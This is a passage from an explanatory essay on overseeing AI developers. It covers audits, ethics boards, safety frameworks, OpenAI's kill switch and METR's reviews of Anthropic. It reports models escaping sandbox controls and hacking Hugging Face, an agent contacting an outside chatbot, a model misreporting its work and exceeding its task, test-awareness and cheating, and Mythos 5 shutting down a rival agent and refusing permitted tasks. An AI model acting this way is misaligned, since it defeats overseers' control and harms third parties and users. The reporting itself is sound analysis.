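Colorado's new law applies when automated technology "materially" influences an important decision about someone. Companies must give notice, keep records and allow human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though xAI's case could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

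Notice and human review help a person who suspects a mistake in her own case, such as a wrong income figure. They are much weaker against bias, because a woman who is refused a loan sees only her own refusal and cannot know that the lender refuses women twice as often as men. An honest annual assessment could have shown the pattern. The attorney general may still be able to find such patterns in the records that companies must keep. Colorado's legislators reasonably worried about imposing a costly process without evidence that it works, but by repealing the law first, they lost the chance to collect that evidence.

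### Audits as rituals

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave the best-known argument against relying on such processes in *The Audit Society* (1997), after a boom in auditing in Britain. Auditors cannot check everything an organisation does, so they check its system of controls, such as procedures, files and signatures. The organisation then learns to produce what auditors can check. Power warns that the paperwork may become separate from the real work, so that, for example, a hospital keeps perfect monitoring forms that no doctor reads. It may also take over the real work, so that staff spend their time on whatever the auditor counts. In both cases the audit reassures the public without making anything safer.

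Much of AI oversight is open to this criticism. In the AI Act's self-check, providers compare a system with their own documents. Amsterdam's Smart Check went through several impact assessments before its pilot failed, and it would be hard to name a question on those forms whose answer would have predicted the failure.

Voluntary standards are even weaker. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organisation to manage its AI with a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. The certificate covers the company's management, not its models, so a certified company could still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.5. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework the same year, which divides the work into govern, map, measure and manage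 and has no official certificate.

Such standards still help an organisation that wants to do well but does not know where to start. A hospital that cannot say who tested its models would learn something from a NIST checklist. But these standards do little to restrain an organisation that does not want to find problems. Colorado's original law would have strengthened them by offering some legal protection to companies that followed either one, but that incentive disappeared with the law.

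### Audits that changed something

Power's argument is about audits in which the organisation controls what the auditor sees, what the public sees and what happens next. Audits have had more effect where the organisation lacked that control.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They named the companies and found that the software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other people. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21% to 2% at Microsoft, from 35% to 4% at the Chinese company Face++ and from 35% to 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

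This is good evidence that publicity can change a system, although nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored earlier, and the named companies could have tuned their software to the test. Better scores also did not settle whether software should guess people's sex at all. Microsoft withdrew the feature in 2022.

The outside researchers needed only photographs and paid access to the software. To audit a benefits model or a hiring tool, they would need records that only the deployer and the vendor have. The researchers who audited the American health-care model needed records of this kind. The AI Act improves access by letting authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain a system's documentation through the market regulator, but academics and journalists have no such right.

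The strongest evidence on how to organise audits comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories had to have their emissions audited but chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, although 59% did. In the experiment's new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

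Factory emissions can be measured against an agreed limit, but people disagree about what makes a hiring tool fair. New York could change how auditors are chosen and paid without settling that disagreement. Employers there choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. The city could instead assign auditors from a pool, recheck some of their figures and publish every report in one place. It could also require large employers that use no covered tool to say so in writing, so that an employer with neither a report nor a statement would be known to have broken the rules.

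## How are the developers of the most capable models overseen, and who can stop a release?

Unlike Gujarat's regulator, which could send a second engineer to measure a factory's smoke, outsiders can rarely repeat a test of a frontier model, because the developer holds the unreleased model and the records of its behavior. Developers have therefore done most of the oversight themselves, first with ethics boards and later with written safety frameworks. American states and the White House have only recently imposed duties on them.

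### Ethics boards that could only advise

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting.

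Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more influential board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put Taser drones in schools. The board had not reviewed that plan. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

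Google could abolish its council at will, so the members had no independence. Axon's board had enough information to judge the police trial, but the chief executive could announce a larger plan without consulting it. Neither body could forbid anything. The strongest action Axon's members could take was to resign in public, and they could do that only once.

Newer bodies can have the same limits. In December 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said it would set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity specialists in an advisory role, according to Coulton's *Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025).

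### The proposal for a veto

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that ethics bodies need a veto. Their main concern is military and surveillance uses of AI research. Committees could block the transfer or deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication. The grounds for a veto would be defined in advance, such as a credible risk that an army will build the work into weapons or that a government will use it to watch a marginalised group. Researchers could appeal, committee members would be protected from retaliation, and people exposed to the technology would have as much voting power as the technical experts.

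The proposal includes a small mathematical model of why ethics review fails without such power. In the model, responsibility is split among n people or organisations, and α is the chance that each one coordinates with the others. The enforceable share of responsibility is then α^(n−1) / n. With the paper's default values, n = 6 and α = 0.95, this is about 13%.

A second formula covers competition, in which an organisation gains funding by being less careful than its rivals. With the default values, every organisation ends up at 15% of full restraint. The model multiplies the two figures, so even a complete ethics review prevents only about 2% of the harm (0.13 × 0.15).

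Sahoo and colleagues model a veto by assuming that the enforceable share is 100% and that restraint equals whatever level the committee demands, so a committee that demands 90% restraint prevents 90% of the harm. The model leaves out ways a real committee can fail, such as poor information or members who depend on the company.

The precedents are also weaker than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They write that research ethics committees have demonstrably reduced harm, but none of the 43 American studies that Abbott and Grady reviewed had measured this. Sahoo and colleagues also cite nuclear inspectors, who cannot impose sanctions and must refer violations to the United Nations Security Council, where a powerful state can protect its allies.

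Sahoo and colleagues admit that hostile interests could capture a veto committee and that institutions might set up committees that never block anything. People also disagree about military work. Some would refuse all of it, while others think a democracy under attack should have the best weapons available, and it isn't obvious that a university committee should settle this instead of an elected government. A veto at one organisation may simply move the work to a rival, as the paper's formula for competition implies.

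A veto could have let Axon's board stop the armed drones it already opposed, but the board would also have needed a rule requiring the chief executive to bring new plans to it first.

### From research to release at OpenAI

The leading developers now rely mainly on published safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They typically set out when the developer will test for dangerous abilities and when it will halt development because its safeguards are not ready.

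Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, such as cyberattacks, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must be in place during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the advice. A safety committee of the board oversees these decisions and can delay a release, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

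OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how a model moves through three stages. The company reviews the model and its safeguards before each move.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, for real work | The model's training, automatic filters and monitoring |
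| Release | The public | The model's training, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

Letting staff use a model is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report, OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past programming work to see how the new model would behave. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests, re-examines the alerts the model triggered during staff use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

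OpenAI investigates any safeguard that fails, even if no one was harmed, so its rules cover near misses, which the European Union's AI Act leaves out. Any employee can propose making an incident public. But if staff disagree, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders.

The stages resemble the phases of a drug trial, but an AI model, unlike a drug, can get out of the laboratory by itself. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

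### Two pauses in training

After the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. There was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

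OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. If an alert suggested that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours before staff shut it down manually. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped" (NDTV, *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models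 until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent blocks.

The software and the reviewer were both quick, but uncertainty over whether to stop caused a delay about five times as long as the 30-minute rule would have allowed. Hospitals have the same weakness when no named person is responsible for a sepsis alert.

OpenAI's technical remedy is a central system called Control Room. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output. Someone still has to order a stop, but the model then stops producing output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop.

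To deal with that problem, OpenAI's guidelines of late September propose that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, and any one could veto it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

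That veto is stronger than any power the Google and Axon boards had, and the people who hold it have the information they need. But they also work for a company that earns money from new models.

In late September, OpenAI itself cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it more often went beyond its task without asking permission. The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can change a decision, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model it badly needed, since the predecessor was less than a month old and chief executive Sam Altman said the new one would not have been good for users.

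### When a model recognises a test

Unlike Amsterdam's welfare model, frontier models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. Developers report signs of this in recent *system cards*, the safety reports they publish with their models, and these signs do not always become rarer in newer models.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected laboratory emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on during them. Researchers noticed the difference only by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

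Suppose an agent would exceed its permissions in 2% of real tasks, but it recognises four out of five tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 test tasks it will fail about four times, not 20. If the next version fails only once, the developer can't tell from the score whether it is safer or just as unsafe but able to recognise 19 tests out of 20.

The problem affects some tests more than others. A model that completes a difficult cyberattack in a test has shown that it can do so. But a low score on a dangerous ability may mean that the model held back, and good behaviour is the easiest result for a model to produce if it recognises the test.

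METR (2026) raised this concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August *Risk Report*, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

Developers have some ways to reduce the problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises tracking how often a model recognises tests and setting a level at which this blocks further progress. Testing models on replayed real work also helps, because the test then looks like an ordinary task. Monitoring a model while staff use it is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road, but by then the model already has access to the company's systems.

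Tests can also mislead when the model has not detected that it is being tested. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports an example from Anthropic's advice on safety tests. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well if the test counts refusals, but it fails to direct a person in crisis to help.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against people's intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. Anthropic sets out its argument in eight claims, much like a safety case. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody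 has noticed. It also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

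They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that a model cannot do much damage gets weaker each time the developer releases a more capable one. The finding that the July models posed little risk is therefore poor evidence about their successors, unless the safeguards have also improved.

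Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but if it had used its veto, the public might never have known the review existed.

A second review, in November, had better terms. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether the redactions affected its findings. METR agreed that the danger from models speeding up AI research was low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning.

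Under a safety framework, the developer currently decides when a model has crossed a threshold. METR could question Anthropic's judgment but not overrule it. Its reviews still have some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Do the model's own values matter more here?

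The earlier dispute over whether safety belongs to the model or to the system around it is different for frontier agents, because they can do many more things than a tool that only sorts X-rays. What an agent does with access to a company's messages and source code depends partly on the values, or stable tendencies, that its training produced.

OpenAI's safeguards change across three stages. During research, it relies mainly on isolating the model. An isolated model is of little use to staff, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour as its access widens.

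The number of actions matters as well. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem. If each took 100 actions a day and one action in 100,000 was harmful, there would be ten harmful actions a day. Monitoring that stopped 95% of them would still let one through every two days. Training that made harmful actions ten times rarer would reduce that to one every 20 days.

The two protections are also linked. Monitoring works better when a model writes out its reasoning openly, including any intention to cheat, so a model that conceals bad tendencies also weakens the monitoring.

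This is a good argument for working on models' values, but not for trusting them yet. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

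Ethical judgment can also make a model unpredictable. ITmedia reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent, but also refused some permitted tasks that it judged unethical. A hospital might welcome an agent that refuses to falsify a record, but object if the agent stopped sending appointment letters because it disagreed with how the hospital ranks its waiting list.

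Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, go further, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If they are right, giving AI systems better values would reduce the need for oversight but not remove it.

### What the law requires

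Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

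These laws let a state punish a company for breaking its published promises. But the company writes the promises, and under California's law it can change them if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

Some companies also keep the document they write for the law separate from their main safety policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the older Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires. Outsiders may have no way to enforce the parts that do.

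*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Gujarat's factories also hired their own auditors under the arrangement in which auditors missed most of the violations.

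The federal government has already held back releases without a licensing law. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Without published criteria, developers cannot know in advance what would satisfy officials, and the public cannot tell whether officials acted for safety or political reasons. ARI wants a defined procedure for restricting models, with government testers checking compliance until there is a reliable market of private testers.

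### Who should be trusted with the decision?

The best argument for leaving these decisions with the developers is that they know the most. Only OpenAI could see the September run as it happened, and METR's judgment of Anthropic depended on what Anthropic showed it. An official who had to approve every training run would need staff as skilled as the developers', while the developers are competing for the same people.

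Developers have also accepted setbacks. OpenAI paused work, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons it says had nothing to do with security incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. He estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

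He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the exchange. Calvin complains, among other things, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, and that its separate compliance framework contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

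Flexibility has some value, because a threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing in 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the new policy still gives the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto major advances. But he reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. ARI says all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around safety commitments in the past two years.

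Company leaders have stopped work when they judged it necessary, which is compatible with the critics' complaint. A binding commitment is meant for times when leaders would prefer to continue, and a promise they can rewrite offers little protection then.

People inside the companies share some of these doubts. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He thinks the companies' culture needs attention as well as their rules and the law. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that people determined to get around a rule will always manage it. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety, thinks developers should probably slow down now, though he speaks only for himself. A committee's formal power to delay a release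 therefore does not guarantee that development will go at the pace its members would choose.

Competition explains part of this, because a company that pauses alone loses ground. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI's 30 November proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models crossed agreed levels of ability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

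OpenAI suggests measuring a model's ability partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.
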